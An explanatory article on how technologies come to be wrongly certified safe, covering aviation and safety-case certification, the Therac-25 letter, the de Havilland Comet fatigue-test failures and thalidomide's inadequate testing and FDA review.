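# Technologies wrongly certified safe and the institutional causes of false assurance

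## How a technology is declared safe

Certification is a formal decision by a firm, a regulator or another authority that a system is safe enough to use. Airliners, medicines, reactors and hospital machines all go through some form of it. The people who depend on them mostly take the decision on trust, because they cannot repeat the tests. Sometimes the authority gets it wrong. False assurance is confidence in a system's safety that the evidence does not support. People can hold it sincerely and give detailed technical reasons for it.

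*An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) describes a woman who developed striped reddening on her hip after treatment at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, with the Therac-25, a radiation machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). The hospital staff looked for a cause themselves, even x-raying the heating pad she slept with, and then asked AECL. In a letter of February 1986, AECL's technical support supervisor replied that her injury "could not have been produced by any malfunction" of the machine, gave two pages of reasons why an overdose was impossible, and added that there had apparently been no similar injuries. The hospital settled on "cause unknown". A year later the machine overdosed another patient there, and the staff reconsidered the first case and concluded that it had overdosed her too.

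### From hazard to approval

Industries divide the work of certifying safety differently, but they do it in much the same order. Engineers list the hazards, judge how severe and how likely each one is, design protections, test them and submit the evidence. An authority then decides whether to approve the system, and someone is supposed to monitor it in use. The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the standard for American military equipment, has eight elements in nearly that order. Civil aviation has documented its own version in unusual detail.

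Engineers first list the hazards, and everything later depends on that list. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes how they do this for a system such as an autopilot. The engineers write down what the autopilot is meant to do and describe its environment, including the airplane, the weather, the sensors and how often they fail, and the people involved. Then they look for circumstances in which the autopilot's intended function and its environment could together lead to harm, such as the nose pitching down without a command. Each hazard may result from several failure modes, which are particular ways a system can fail.

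The search for hazards has to stop somewhere, and nuclear engineers call the stopping point the design basis. It consists of the worst events a system is required to withstand, and the design leaves out anything worse. In aviation, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, similarly limits the outside conditions a manufacturer should consider to the severity that certification standards and precedent have established.

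The next step is to limit how likely a failure may be according to how severe it is. The FAA classifies failures by their effects and sets a maximum average probability per flight hour for each class.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margin, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margin, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
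| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

A billion hours is about 114,000 years of continuous flying, so no test program can observe the last figure directly. Engineers calculate it from the failure rates of parts. If two devices each fail in one hour out of 100,000, and the airplane is lost only when both fail in the same hour, the chance is 1 in 100,000 multiplied by itself, or 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the limit. This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a shared power supply can disable both devices, the chance of losing the airplane is at least the chance that the power supply fails, which could be near 1 in 100,000. For this reason the FAA tells manufacturers to look for common causes, and does not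 allow designs in which a single failure would be catastrophic. It also calls its figures guidelines, and says that meeting them is "some, but not necessarily sufficient, evidence" of compliance. Even a correct calculation leaves out any hazard that the engineers did not list.

Protections against the listed hazards, such as backup systems, warnings and physical barriers, can create new hazards. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then ask what happens if that system fails. They add any new hazards to the list, revise the requirements, and repeat the process until they find no more.

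The system must then pass a test regime, the set of tests and conditions required for approval. Under US federal regulations (eCFR), the manufacturer carries out the necessary inspections and tests, and the FAA may add any it needs. The manufacturer submits the design, test reports and computations, along with a statement certifying that it has complied. If the FAA agrees, the manufacturer is entitled to a certificate. The burden of proof therefore lies with the manufacturer. This arrangement is demanding on paper, but it means that the party with the most to gain from approval produces most of the evidence. Where the regulator delegates, the manufacturer's own staff also carry out parts of the certification.

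Approval rests on a forecast of how a system will behave in use, and that forecast can prove wrong. An adverse signal is a test result or a report from use that suggests the system may be unsafe, such as the Yakima hospital's inquiry. At the end of the letter, AECL's supervisor wrote that the matter had gone to the company's Hazards Committee, "as is normal practice".

Bloomfield and Rushby write that no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step at which engineers check that the system as built satisfies its safety requirements. They trace the failures to requirements that did not cover the hazards, often because someone had described the environment wrongly or missed a hazard. Their claim must refer to how engineers design and check the systems on board, since airplanes also crash because of bad maintenance and pilot error. Rushby had already made a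 similar observation about airborne software in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (2015), so the two statements are closer to one expert judgment than to two findings. If the judgment is right, a system can pass every check and still be dangerous, because the checks compare it with requirements that don't cover every hazard.

### Rules and safety cases

One of two ways an authority can ask for evidence is rule-based approval, in which it gives the manufacturer a list of requirements and passes any system that meets them. Rushby traces this method to the steam boiler. An American act of 1852 required builders to test boilers with water under pressure and to fit a safety valve, and Britain passed comparable laws. British boilers exploded 561 times in the decade from 1866 and 317 times in the decade from 1886. Deaths fell from 636 to 185, even though working pressures more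 than doubled in the last 15 years or so of that period. Rushby cites an 1899 assessment that credited better design, better operation and improvements such as drilling rivet holes instead of punching them.

Rules based on past accidents suited boilers because boilers kept failing in the same ways. Such rules are less useful against unfamiliar hazards. In 1862, a broken engine beam blocked the only shaft of Hartley Colliery and 204 miners suffocated. Parliament then required every seam to have two exits, which was sensible but did not address hazards of other kinds. Modern regulators know this problem. When a design has a novel feature that existing rules do not adequately cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that product, but someone at the FAA must first recognize that the feature is novel and that it matters.

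A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* entry calls for a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" and ties it to a particular application and operating environment, so a case for one use does not carry over to another. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) links the method to a series of British disasters: the fire at the Windscale reactor in 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical plant in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. The principle behind the method came from a British government committee under Lord Robens, which argued in 1972 that those who create a risk are responsible for controlling it and that regulators should set goals and leave the methods open. When the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people, the offshore industry still worked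 under an older permit system. Lord Cullen's inquiry recommended safety cases, and within a decade reportable offshore accidents in Britain had fallen by more than 75 percent, according to Rushby. This before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of safety cases from the effects of other changes operators made after the disaster.

A safety case has a claim, some evidence, and an argument that the evidence is enough to establish the claim. For example, engineers might argue that a component is safe because it is safe in the air, on the ground and in the transition between them, with test results to support each part. This argument works only if the component has no fourth mode of operation. A list of requirements would involve the same assumption, but a safety case makes it easier to see because the argument is written out. This is the main attraction of the method, and Bloomfield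 and Rushby recommend it for AI systems as well. The evidence still supports the claim without guaranteeing it, because engineers cannot test every path through even moderately sized software.

Rushby favors safety cases but worries that too few people may examine each one. A whole industry has debated the standard guidelines for aircraft software, whereas a safety case written for one product may have no readers beyond its developers and the regulator, and people tend to seek information that confirms what they already believe. He proposes having several reviewers look for "defeaters", specific reasons why a step in the argument might fail, and building most cases from templates that the wider community has already examined.

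Experience in Britain gives that worry some weight. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who led the inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod in 2006, accuses the military of having drifted into "paper safety". He says consultants who might never have visited the aircraft wrote enormous documents arguing that it was safe, when they should have been asking what could make it unsafe. Auditors checked whether the process had been followed but did not examine the substance. Some years earlier, a witness had complained to Lord Cullen that railway auditors also seldom asked whether the safety case itself was adequate. Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable, but he wanted the armed services to write their own, keep them short, and rename them "risk cases" so that nobody would start by assuming safety.

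So an applicant can treat either kind of approval as an exercise in compliance. But a system can meet the written requirements and still harm the people who use it. The Boeing 737 MAX is a notorious example. In 2020 the majority staff of a US House committee concluded that "a compliant airplane suffered from two deadly crashes in less than five months", and took this as clear evidence that the regulatory system was fundamentally flawed (quoted in Axios, *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX*, 2020). The committee's chairman, Peter DeFazio, said "it was compliant and not safe" (WHYY, *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane*). Rappler reported that Republicans on the committee rejected that verdict on the regulatory system and pointed to changes already made and others on the way.

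American law requires more than compliance. The FAA must find both that an airplane meets the requirements and that "no feature or characteristic makes it unsafe". The second finding can stop a compliant but dangerous airplane only if officials know about and understand the feature that makes it dangerous. An official who has never heard of that feature will make the finding in good faith.

### What counts as false assurance

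False assurance is defined by the evidence behind an approval, not by whether an accident follows. An approval based on weak evidence is still false assurance if luck or careful operators prevent accidents, and deaths can follow an approval that was well supported.

The second possibility is an accepted risk that materialized. The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as risk that the responsible authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. The FAA also accepts some risk. It expects that a failure in its "hazardous" class, which may kill a small number of people, could happen a few times over the service life of an airplane type. Such a failure is a real loss, but it does not make the certificate wrong. The certificate is wrong if the failure rate is far above the one the authority accepted. Suppose a system is certified at one catastrophic failure per billion hours,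 and its fleet has flown a million hours. If the figure is right, the chance of at least one such failure by then is about 1 in 1,000, and the chance of two is about 1 in 2 million. Two failures would therefore be strong evidence that the figure is wrong. An authority also cannot have accepted a risk that it did not know existed, so "all technology carries risk" is no defense when the hazard was never identified.

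Fraud should also be distinguished from false assurance. If a manufacturer and the inspector who signs the certificate both know that a product is dangerous, neither holds a false assurance, because the evidence did not mislead them. Real cases are seldom this clear. The House staff found that Boeing had "withheld crucial information" from the FAA, airlines and pilots. When one party conceals a danger and another honestly believes the product is safe, the second party still holds a false assurance, and it is worth asking why the concealment worked. AECL's letter is a borderline case. The AECL supervisor wrote that there had apparently been no similar injuries, yet the company had modified the Yakima machine five months before because of an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario. Leveson and Turner do not accuse the company of lying. They say only that it "seems odd" that AECL staff reportedly gave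 a similar denial to a Texas hospital a few weeks later.

### Four questions for every case

The same four questions apply to any approval that proved wrong: what did the authority certify, on what evidence, what did the evidence leave out, and who could have noticed?

The wording of an approval matters because certificates often cover less than people remember. An authority may have approved a technology for one use, dose or range of conditions, and others then relied on the approval for more. The decision has to be judged on the evidence the authority had at the time, since later investigations always have more. That evidence may have left out a hazard nobody listed, a condition outside the test regime, an event beyond the design basis, or a report that never reached the people deciding. Most disputes over blame are about who had both the information and the standing to object before the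 harm, which is a stricter test than whether the danger looks obvious now.

In the Yakima letter, AECL assured the hospital that neither a malfunction nor an operator error could have caused the injury. It relied on technical reasoning and a supposed absence of other cases, and left out the overdose in Hamilton. The hospital's staff had fairly sophisticated physics support, but they could not investigate the machine any further and had no other incidents to compare with theirs. There had been three incidents by then, and Leveson and Turner conclude that the manufacturer and the government agencies should have become suspicious if someone had reported all three to them.

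## The de Havilland Comet: a fatigue test that misled its designers

The de Havilland Comet, the first jet airliner to carry passengers, entered service with the state-owned British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952. In 1954 two Comets broke up over the Mediterranean, one near Elba on 10 January and one near Naples on 8 April, killing all 56 people aboard the two aircraft. Lord Cohen's public inquiry concluded in the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Report of the Court of Inquiry into the Accidents to Comet G-ALYP* (1955) that metal fatigue had burst the cabin of the Elba aircraft, and that the same explanation appeared to fit the Naples one. Yet in September 1953 de Havilland had finished a fatigue test on part of a Comet cabin and taken the result as proof of an ample safety margin.

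### What the rules asked of a pressure cabin

Through fatigue, metal that can carry a heavy steady load may still break under a lighter load repeated many times. Cracks start where the stress is highest, usually at a hole, a corner or a flaw, and lengthen a little with each repetition until the remaining metal gives way. The higher the stress, the fewer repetitions it takes.

The Comet cruised above 35,000 feet, about twice as high as other airliners of the time, because jet engines were economical only at high altitude. To let passengers breathe, the aircraft kept its cabin at the air pressure found at 8,000 feet. At cruising altitude, the pressure inside exceeded the pressure outside by 8.25 pounds per square inch, or more than half a ton on every square foot. This difference, the working pressure, was about 50 percent greater than in other airliners, and it rose and fell once per flight.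 De Havilland also had to keep the structure light. According to *The Real Story of the Comet Disasters* (Withey, 2019), most of the skin was 0.71 millimeters thick.

British rules for the cabin dealt mainly with strength. The cabin had to hold one and a third times the working pressure without permanent deformation, and the design had to allow for twice the working pressure before the material reached its limit. De Havilland went further, designing for two and a half times the working pressure and testing two cabin sections to twice the working pressure. Its engineers believed that a cabin which survived double pressure undamaged would never fail from fatigue in normal use, and so did the Air Registration Board, to which the government had delegated airworthiness work. The Comet's full certificate, issued early in 1952, was therefore based on strength tests and the assumption that strength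 guaranteed a long life.

Doubts about that assumption arose later the same year. A military committee that included de Havilland's chief structural engineer, R. H. T. Harper, drafted a requirement for repeated loading of pressure cabins. In June 1953 the Board proposed its own version for airliners, which called for applying one and a quarter times the working pressure 15,000 times. The 15,000 applications covered a lifetime of flights, and the extra quarter allowed for differences between cabins built to the same drawings.

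De Havilland responded by pressurizing the 26-foot front test section about 16,000 times to roughly the working pressure, without the extra quarter. The skin failed at the corner of a window after 18,000 such cycles in all, apparently counting some 2,000 from earlier tests. De Havilland wanted the Comet to last for 10,000 flights, or about ten years, and in July 1953 no Comet had made more than about 800, so the cabin seemed to have years of life left.

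### Flying again without a cause

BOAC suspended its Comet services as soon as it heard of the Elba crash. A committee under Charles Abell, one of its senior engineers, with members from the airline, de Havilland and the Board, listed the possible causes. It thought an engine fire most likely, but also listed vibrating control surfaces, faulty flying controls, gusts, fatigue in the wings and a defective window panel. BOAC and de Havilland then modified the fleet to deal with these possibilities. The court described "a large number" of modifications, while Historical RFA's *The Crash of BOAC Comet Yoke Peter and RFA Sea Salvor* puts the number at about fifty.

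None of the changes addressed fatigue in the cabin. Abell's committee had no reason to suspect the cabin's main structure, and de Havilland's designers still thought the 18,000 cycles had removed any doubt about its fatigue life. The 1953 test had first falsely reassured people about aircraft already in service, and it then led them to overlook the real cause when they were trying to consider every possible one.

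The minister asked two bodies for advice. Lord Brabazon, who chaired the Air Registration Board, wrote that the modifications would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". The Air Safety Board, a separate advisory body, acknowledged that nobody had found a satisfactory explanation for Elba. An Indian court had blamed a violent storm for the loss of another Comet near Calcutta in May 1953, but the board could not rule out that the two accidents shared a cause. It still recommended returning the Comet to normal service. Brabazon also sat on the Air Safety Board, so the two bodies' advice was not fully independent.

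Passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954, with much of the wreckage still on the seabed. The Naples aircraft broke up 16 days later. The following week, when nobody could yet tell passengers what the risk was, Stewart (1954) observed in *Comet Questions* that travelers will accept risks if they know what they are.

The court blamed no one for the decision. It reasoned that there had been only one unexplained accident, and that neither Britain nor other countries made a practice of grounding a whole type after one. The first point is hard to reconcile with the Air Safety Board's admission that the Elba and Calcutta accidents might have had a common cause. The court described the custom fairly, but the custom put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted the aircraft grounded. The same custom is relevant to the Boeing 737 MAX's continued flight after its first crash.

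### The test in the water tank

After Naples the government withdrew the Comet's certificate and gave the investigation to the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), its research center at Farnborough. On 18 April the RAE's director, Sir Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin under repeated loading. Engineers took a Comet that had already flown for BOAC, put it in a tank, and filled the cabin and tank with water. They then repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure while flexing the wings to imitate gusts. They used water because a cabin full of compressed air would have burst with the force of a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence.

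The cabin failed in late June at the corner of an escape-hatch window. It had made 1,230 pressurized flights before the test and the equivalent of 1,830 in the tank.

| Cabin | Highest pressure applied | Pressure cycles | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's front test section | Twice working pressure | About 16,000 in the 1953 test, 18,000 in all | Cracked at a window corner |
| Elba aircraft (G-ALYP) | One and a third times | 1,290 flights | Broke up in flight |
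| Naples aircraft (G-ALYY) | One and a third times | 900 flights | Broke up in flight, probably from the same cause |
| RAE tank aircraft (G-ALYU) | One and a third times | 3,060, flown and simulated | Split at an escape-hatch window |

The tank did not reproduce engine vibration or the loads of takeoff and landing, so the head of the RAE's structures department suggested that 3,060 cycles in the tank might equal about 2,500 real flights, only a quarter of the intended life.

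Both lost aircraft had passed a pressure test at 11 pounds per square inch, a third above the working pressure, within about two months of breaking up. Such a test can establish that a cabin is strong enough on the day, but not how many more flights it will survive.

The tank test produced a failure less than ten weeks after Hall's decision. The suspension after Elba had also lasted ten weeks, as The Press reported in *Comet Flights Resume* (1954). Unlike Abell's committee, the RAE had the whole government's support by June, but the decisive experiment required someone to doubt the earlier test, not new science.

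### Why the test section lasted so long

The metal around an opening in a cabin's skin has to carry the load, and stress concentrates at the corners. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 pounds per square inch near the window corners, averaged over two or three inches. The alloy could bear about 65,000. The RAE measured how far the skin of the tank aircraft stretched and estimated a stress of 43,000 at the edge.

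De Havilland found this hard to believe. If the edge carried 43,000 at the working pressure, it should have carried 86,000 when the company tested its own section to twice that pressure, and the section should have broken. The court's technical assessors explained why it had not. Beyond a certain stress, the alloy stretches permanently. The metal at the corners had done so at double pressure, so the stress there never reached 86,000. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin returned to its original size and squeezed the stretched metal. The next time the pressure rose, the corners started from compression and reached a lower peak stress than the corners of a new cabin would.

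De Havilland then used this section for its fatigue test. The double-pressure test had relieved the stress at the points where cracks would start, and no Comet in service had undergone that test. The FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1* attributes the section's long life "in large part" to this effect. The court was more careful, calling it "at any rate a partial explanation" and saying there could be no direct proof.

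The section was also built differently from a real cabin. De Havilland had closed its open end with a stiff bulkhead so that it would hold pressure. The bulkhead was close to the relevant windows and may have changed the stress around them, but the assessors could not tell whether it made the section stronger or weaker.

Chance must have played some part too. At high stress, the most durable of several structures built to the same drawings can last at least nine times as long as the least durable. If de Havilland happened to test one of the most durable, a section that lasted 18,000 cycles would be compatible with others failing at 2,000, even without preloading. Testing one specimen could therefore never have established a safe life of 10,000 flights. But 18,000 cycles is twenty times the Naples aircraft's 900 flights, so ordinary ninefold variation does not explain the whole difference.

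Harper told the inquiry that he had known the earlier loading might lengthen the section's life. He had considered the margin, about twenty to one over the most-flown Comet, so large that this did not matter, at least for the immediate future. The court found his view reasonable given what engineers then knew. But he had no measurement of how much life the earlier loading had added, and getting one would have required testing a section that had never been overloaded.

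Walter Tye, the Board's chief technical officer, accepted the official explanation that the cabin had burst but doubted that fatigue was the cause. He thought it improbable that two cabins would fail at around 1,000 flights if a typical one lasted about 3,000. The RAE replied that lives of 900, 1,290 and 3,060 flights were well within the normal spread. Tye could not suggest another cause, and the wreckage of the Elba aircraft was strong evidence against his view because it showed signs of fatigue where the cabin first broke.

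### The square windows

The Elba aircraft first broke at an opening in the roof that housed a radio direction-finding aerial. The court thought the crack had probably begun at the edge of a bolt hole near a corner of that opening. Investigators never found where the Naples aircraft failed, because its wreckage lay too deep to recover. Aerossurance's *Common Comet Misconceptions and Collaborative Contribution to Safety* lists the claim that the Comet crashed because of square passenger windows among the common errors about the aircraft.

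The popular version is partly right. The court named high stress around the corners of "the windows and other cut-outs" as the fundamental cause, and the FAA mostly blames their squarish shape. But the court also stressed that small local features, such as a bolt hole, raised the stress further. Rounder windows would not have removed these features. In tests of the later Comet 2, which had rounded windows, cracks started at rivet holes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Fatigue cracked fuselage of Comet 2 jet aircraft*.

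The metallurgist Paul Withey (1997), in *Fatigue Failure of the De-Havilland Comet-I*, estimated that the crack in the Elba aircraft grew from a defect about a tenth of a millimeter long. In the 2019 lecture, Withey instead measured a starting flaw of about 1.5 millimeters on a replica of the broken surface, and used a formula in which the growth per flight depends on the fifth power of the stress and on the crack's length to the power 2.5:

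growth per flight = C × stress⁵ × (π × crack length)^2.5

Withey derived C, a constant for the alloy, from the RAE's tank tests. Adding up the crack's growth from 1.5 to 165 millimeters gives a calculated life of 1,272 flights, close to the actual 1,290. The crack takes nearly two thirds of the calculated flights to reach three millimeters. It grew beneath a reinforcing plate, where inspectors could not see it.

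The close match is weak evidence. Withey used a calculated stress of 128 megapascals, whereas the RAE had measured about 69 in the general skin. The same formula gives about 28,000 flights with the measured stress, and about 74,000 with Withey's stress and the smaller flaw from 1997. The real crack grew toward the window, where the stress rose rapidly, so no single stress value can be right. The calculation makes it plausible that the crack started from a manufacturing flaw at the bolt hole, but it cannot determine the size of the flaw or the life of the cabin.

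### How fatigue testing changed

During the inquiry the Board announced that it would require at least two airframes of each new prototype, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests, and that complete pressure cabins would have to be tested in a water tank. A British rule of July 1956, according to the FAA, called for repeated loading of a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work". De Havilland promised thicker skin and redesigned openings, and the court recommended much wider use of strain gauges so that designers would measure stress at critical points.

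The court left the inspection system unchanged. De Havilland's own inspectors checked its aircraft under the Board's supervision, and critics wanted inspectors who answered directly to the Board. The court replied that a maker must remain responsible for its product and that a second set of inspectors would add expense. Independent inspectors would probably have missed this danger, because they would have compared each Comet with its drawings, and the mistake was in the stress estimates used to produce those drawings.

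Designers also became less willing to rely on a predicted life. The Comet followed the "safe-life" approach, in which engineers calculate and test how long a part will last and replace or repair it before that time is up. Boeing and other manufacturers designed their early jets to be "fail-safe", with alternative paths for the load and features to stop a crack from spreading. Modern rules combine the two in an approach called "damage tolerance". Designers must assume that cracks will occur and ensure that the structure stays safe until an inspection can find them.

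## Thalidomide: animal tests that never covered pregnancy

The West German company Chemie Grünenthal began selling the sedative thalidomide in late 1957 as Contergan and advertised it as completely harmless. It reached 46 countries, and many doctors gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. Taken in early pregnancy, it could stop a child's limbs from forming properly and damage the heart, eyes, ears and other organs. *Thalidomide‐induced teratogenesis* (Vargesson, 2015) puts the number of children harmed at more than 10,000.

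Grünenthal appears never to have given thalidomide to a pregnant animal before selling it, whereas De Havilland had at least tested the part of the Comet that later failed.

### What the 1956 tests measured

Three Grünenthal researchers published the first animal results in 1956, and Botting's *The History of Thalidomide* (2002) describes them in detail. Thalidomide calmed mice, and doses above 5,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight did not kill them. Phenobarbitone, an established sedative, killed half the mice at 300 milligrams per kilogram. Mice, rats, guinea pigs and rabbits also seemed to tolerate smaller doses of thalidomide for 30 days. The researchers proposed thalidomide as a sleeping pill that nobody could use for suicide.

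But a swallowed drug can poison an animal only to the extent that the animal absorbs it. Thalidomide barely dissolves in water, so most of a huge dose can pass through the gut without reaching the blood. The researchers never measured drug levels in the animals' blood or tissues, so their test could not distinguish a harmless drug from a dangerous one that stayed in the gut. They knew about the low solubility, but asserted without evidence that the results also indicated "extremely low toxicity".

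George Somers, chief pharmacologist at the Distillers Company, which sold thalidomide in Britain and the Commonwealth, got similar results but interpreted them more cautiously. He wrote in 1960 that "the absence of toxicity" might well be "due to a limited absorption", and that nobody had yet studied absorption because there was no suitable method. Some months after his first experiments, he tested finely ground thalidomide in sugar solution, a form Grünenthal had just started selling as a sedative for children, and found it highly toxic to mice. Distillers nevertheless kept thalidomide on the market until November 1961.

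The evidence from patients was no better. A report published alongside the 1956 animal paper covered 300 people but had no placebo group and omitted how long they took the drug. Widukind Lenz, the pediatrician who later helped expose thalidomide's dangers, thought neither paper should have been accepted for publication.

In Britain, no independent body had to judge the evidence that a drug was safe. The politician Kenneth Robinson said in 1963 that a manufacturer could market any product "however inadequately tested". The company itself certified thalidomide as safe, and its claim that the drug was "completely harmless" covered every user, including those on whom nobody had any data.

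Grünenthal maintains that its testing met the standards of the time, and Vargesson notes that people still dispute exactly what the company tested. Botting responds with the example of meprobamate, another sedative, whose developer published his animal work in 1954. He had measured how much of the drug was excreted in urine, fed it to rats for 15 months, mated them and examined the newborns. This example shows that a developer could check both absorption and offspring two years before Grünenthal published, though it does not establish what most companies did.

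### Reports of nerve damage

In October 1959 a neurologist named Voss asked Grünenthal whether Contergan could damage nerves, because three of his patients had developed nerve disease after taking it for a year. The company answered that "no such side effects have come to our notice". Yet since April its representatives had been hearing from doctors and pharmacists about cold hands and feet, tingling and giddiness. Much like AECL's letter to the Yakima hospital in 1986, the reply left a doctor who had seen a few cases believing that nobody else had seen any.

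Voss described his patients at a congress in Düsseldorf in April 1960, and other doctors then came forward. Grünenthal representatives tried to persuade another neurologist, Frenkel, to withdraw or delay a paper on 20 patients. He refused, but for unclear reasons the paper did not appear until May 1961. By the end of that month doctors knew of at least 1,300 cases, and Grünenthal took steps to have the drug supplied only on prescription.

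These cases of nerve damage were a warning about other harm too, because they showed that people could absorb enough thalidomide to be lastingly injured, whatever had happened in the mice. Grünenthal treated the damage as a side effect of long use, and requiring a prescription was a reasonable response to that. But the requirement did little to protect pregnant women, many of whom got the drug from their doctors and could be harmed by a very small amount. The Society of Toxicology's *The Tragedy of Birth Defects* (2018) cites reports that 50 milligrams at the wrong time can cause defects in up to half of pregnancies.

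### Why doctors missed the cause

The first known victim was born in December 1956, before Contergan went on sale. The father worked for Grünenthal and had brought samples of the drug home for his wife. By August 1961 Lenz estimated that severe limb defects had become ten times as common in Hamburg, and perhaps a hundred times as common in some other West German towns. Doctors suspected a single new cause but took months longer to find it.

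The link between thalidomide and the birth defects was hard to see, partly because of timing. Thalidomide harms the embryo only from about day 20 to day 36 after fertilization, roughly 6 percent of a pregnancy, and women who took it later often had healthy children. Other mothers of injured children believed they had never taken it, because some combination medicines contained thalidomide without naming it. The drug also did little to the mother beyond making her drowsy. When Lenz asked one parent about drugs, the parent listed ten but did not mention Contergan.

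Another pediatrician, H. Weicker, came close to identifying the cause in August 1961. Five of the 20 case histories he had collected mentioned Contergan. But he believed that Americans used thalidomide widely and had seen no such births, so he dismissed it. His reasoning was sound, but the drug had never gone on sale in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a medical officer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), explains in recollections published by the agency that a letter from the German company had given the impression that it was. Weicker had also written to American hospitals to ask about such births. Only Cincinnati reported any, and he apparently discounted them as unlike the German outbreak. Richardson-Merrell, the company trying to bring thalidomide to the American market, was based in Cincinnati.

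In Sydney the obstetrician William McBride worked from far fewer cases. Between 4 May and 8 June 1961 he delivered three babies with similar limb defects, at a hospital where he had never seen such a defect before, and found that thalidomide was the only drug all three mothers had received. The hospital stopped using it on 13 June. McBride twice asked a professor of pharmacology to test it on animals, but the professor thought the evidence too circumstantial to justify the expense. Distillers' Australian staff promised to pass his concern to London, but it did not arrive until 21 November.

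Lenz had by then made the connection independently. In November he visited two more families and learned that both mothers had taken Contergan. Weicker rechecked his records and found evidence of the drug in 34 cases. Lenz telephoned Grünenthal, which offered to send someone to visit him. He decided not to wait and set out his reasons for suspecting the drug in a registered letter on 16 November. The companies withdrew thalidomide in West Germany and Britain by the end of the month. Births of injured children then dwindled, which persuaded most of the remaining doubters.

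### The American application

The United States, unlike Britain, already required companies to submit evidence of safety. Congress had passed the law in 1938 after an untested medicine killed 107 people, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*. Approval was automatic unless the FDA objected to an application within 60 days. Officially, the company had to prove its drug was safe, but a reviewer who lost track of the date could approve a drug by accident, and Kelsey had heard that this had happened once.

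Merrell applied in September 1960. Kelsey had joined the agency the month before, and her supervisors gave her thalidomide because they expected a sleeping pill to be easy to review. She and two colleagues found problems with the application. The pharmacologist asked whether the drug seemed safe in animals only because they absorbed so little of it, a caveat Somers had also raised. Kelsey objected that many of the roughly thirty doctors' reports were "more testimonials than scientific studies". Several times, she declared the application incomplete, Merrell sent more material, and the 60-day review period began again.

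Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about nerve damage in patients taking thalidomide. Merrell's representative, Joseph Murray, had also seen the letter but had not mentioned it in their telephone calls. He went to Europe and came back suggesting that the damage was not very serious and might come from poor diet. Kelsey was not convinced. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could injure an adult's nerves, up to nine months of it might injure a fetus. Merrell had studied the drug only in late pregnancy. The company was unwilling to do a longer study but offered to put a warning on the label. Murray's suggestion about diet resembles Merck's later response to heart attacks in a trial of its painkiller Vioxx, which also offered an explanation that did not blame the drug.

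Murray argued in September 1961 that so many people had used the drug that any trouble in pregnancy would already have shown up. He was relying on Europe's experience, weeks after Weicker had relied on America's. Europe was having an epidemic of birth defects that nobody had yet connected with thalidomide.

Kelsey objected that nobody had shown thalidomide to be safe. She never predicted missing limbs, and says that the news from Germany surprised her. The delay also mattered, because the 1938 law required no tests in pregnant animals. If Merrell had submitted good clinical studies in 1960, the FDA might well have approved the drug before anyone knew of the danger.

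The law also let companies distribute unapproved drugs for testing but had no explicit or detailed provision for overseeing the tests, as the historian John Swann explains in Smithsonian Magazine's *The Woman Who Stood Between America and a Generation of 'Thalidomide Babies'*. Merrell had given thalidomide to more than 1,000 doctors, telling some that they need not bother much with records. An estimated 20,000 patients received it. The FDA had known of only thirty or forty of these doctors before it got the full list in April 1962. It eventually linked ten injured children to Merrell's test supplies and at least seven to tablets from abroad, but Kelsey did not think the count was complete.

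Congress unanimously passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Companies now needed the FDA's explicit approval to sell a new drug, not just its failure to object, and they had to prove that the drug was effective as well as safe. Together with regulations issued in 1963, the amendments required companies to send the FDA their animal data before testing a drug on people, report alarming side effects immediately, and make sure that patients consented. The effectiveness rule would not have stopped thalidomide, which was a good sedative, but the controls on human testing addressed what Merrell had done.

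### Whether animal tests could have caught it

Somers began giving thalidomide to pregnant rabbits after the withdrawal, and by April 1962 he had reported young with shortened forelegs. Botting, who writes in defense of animal experiments, concludes that insufficient animal testing caused the disaster. Developmental Biology Online's *Thalidomide as a Teratogen* concludes instead that thalidomide showed the limits of animal models, because pregnant mice and rats given the drug do not produce malformed young.

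The results vary greatly by species. The rabbit and rat results below come from Botting, and the mouse and human doses come from *Comparative Genomics Identifies Putative Interspecies Mechanisms Underlying Crbn-Sall4-Linked Thalidomide Embryopathy*.

| Species | Effect of thalidomide in pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Human | Characteristic defects at 0.5 mg per kg |
| Rabbit | Shortened forelegs at 150 mg per kg, and later at 30 |
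| Rat | Some malformations, but more often the fetus dies and the mother's body resorbs it |
| Mouse | No characteristic defects even at 4,000 mg per kg |

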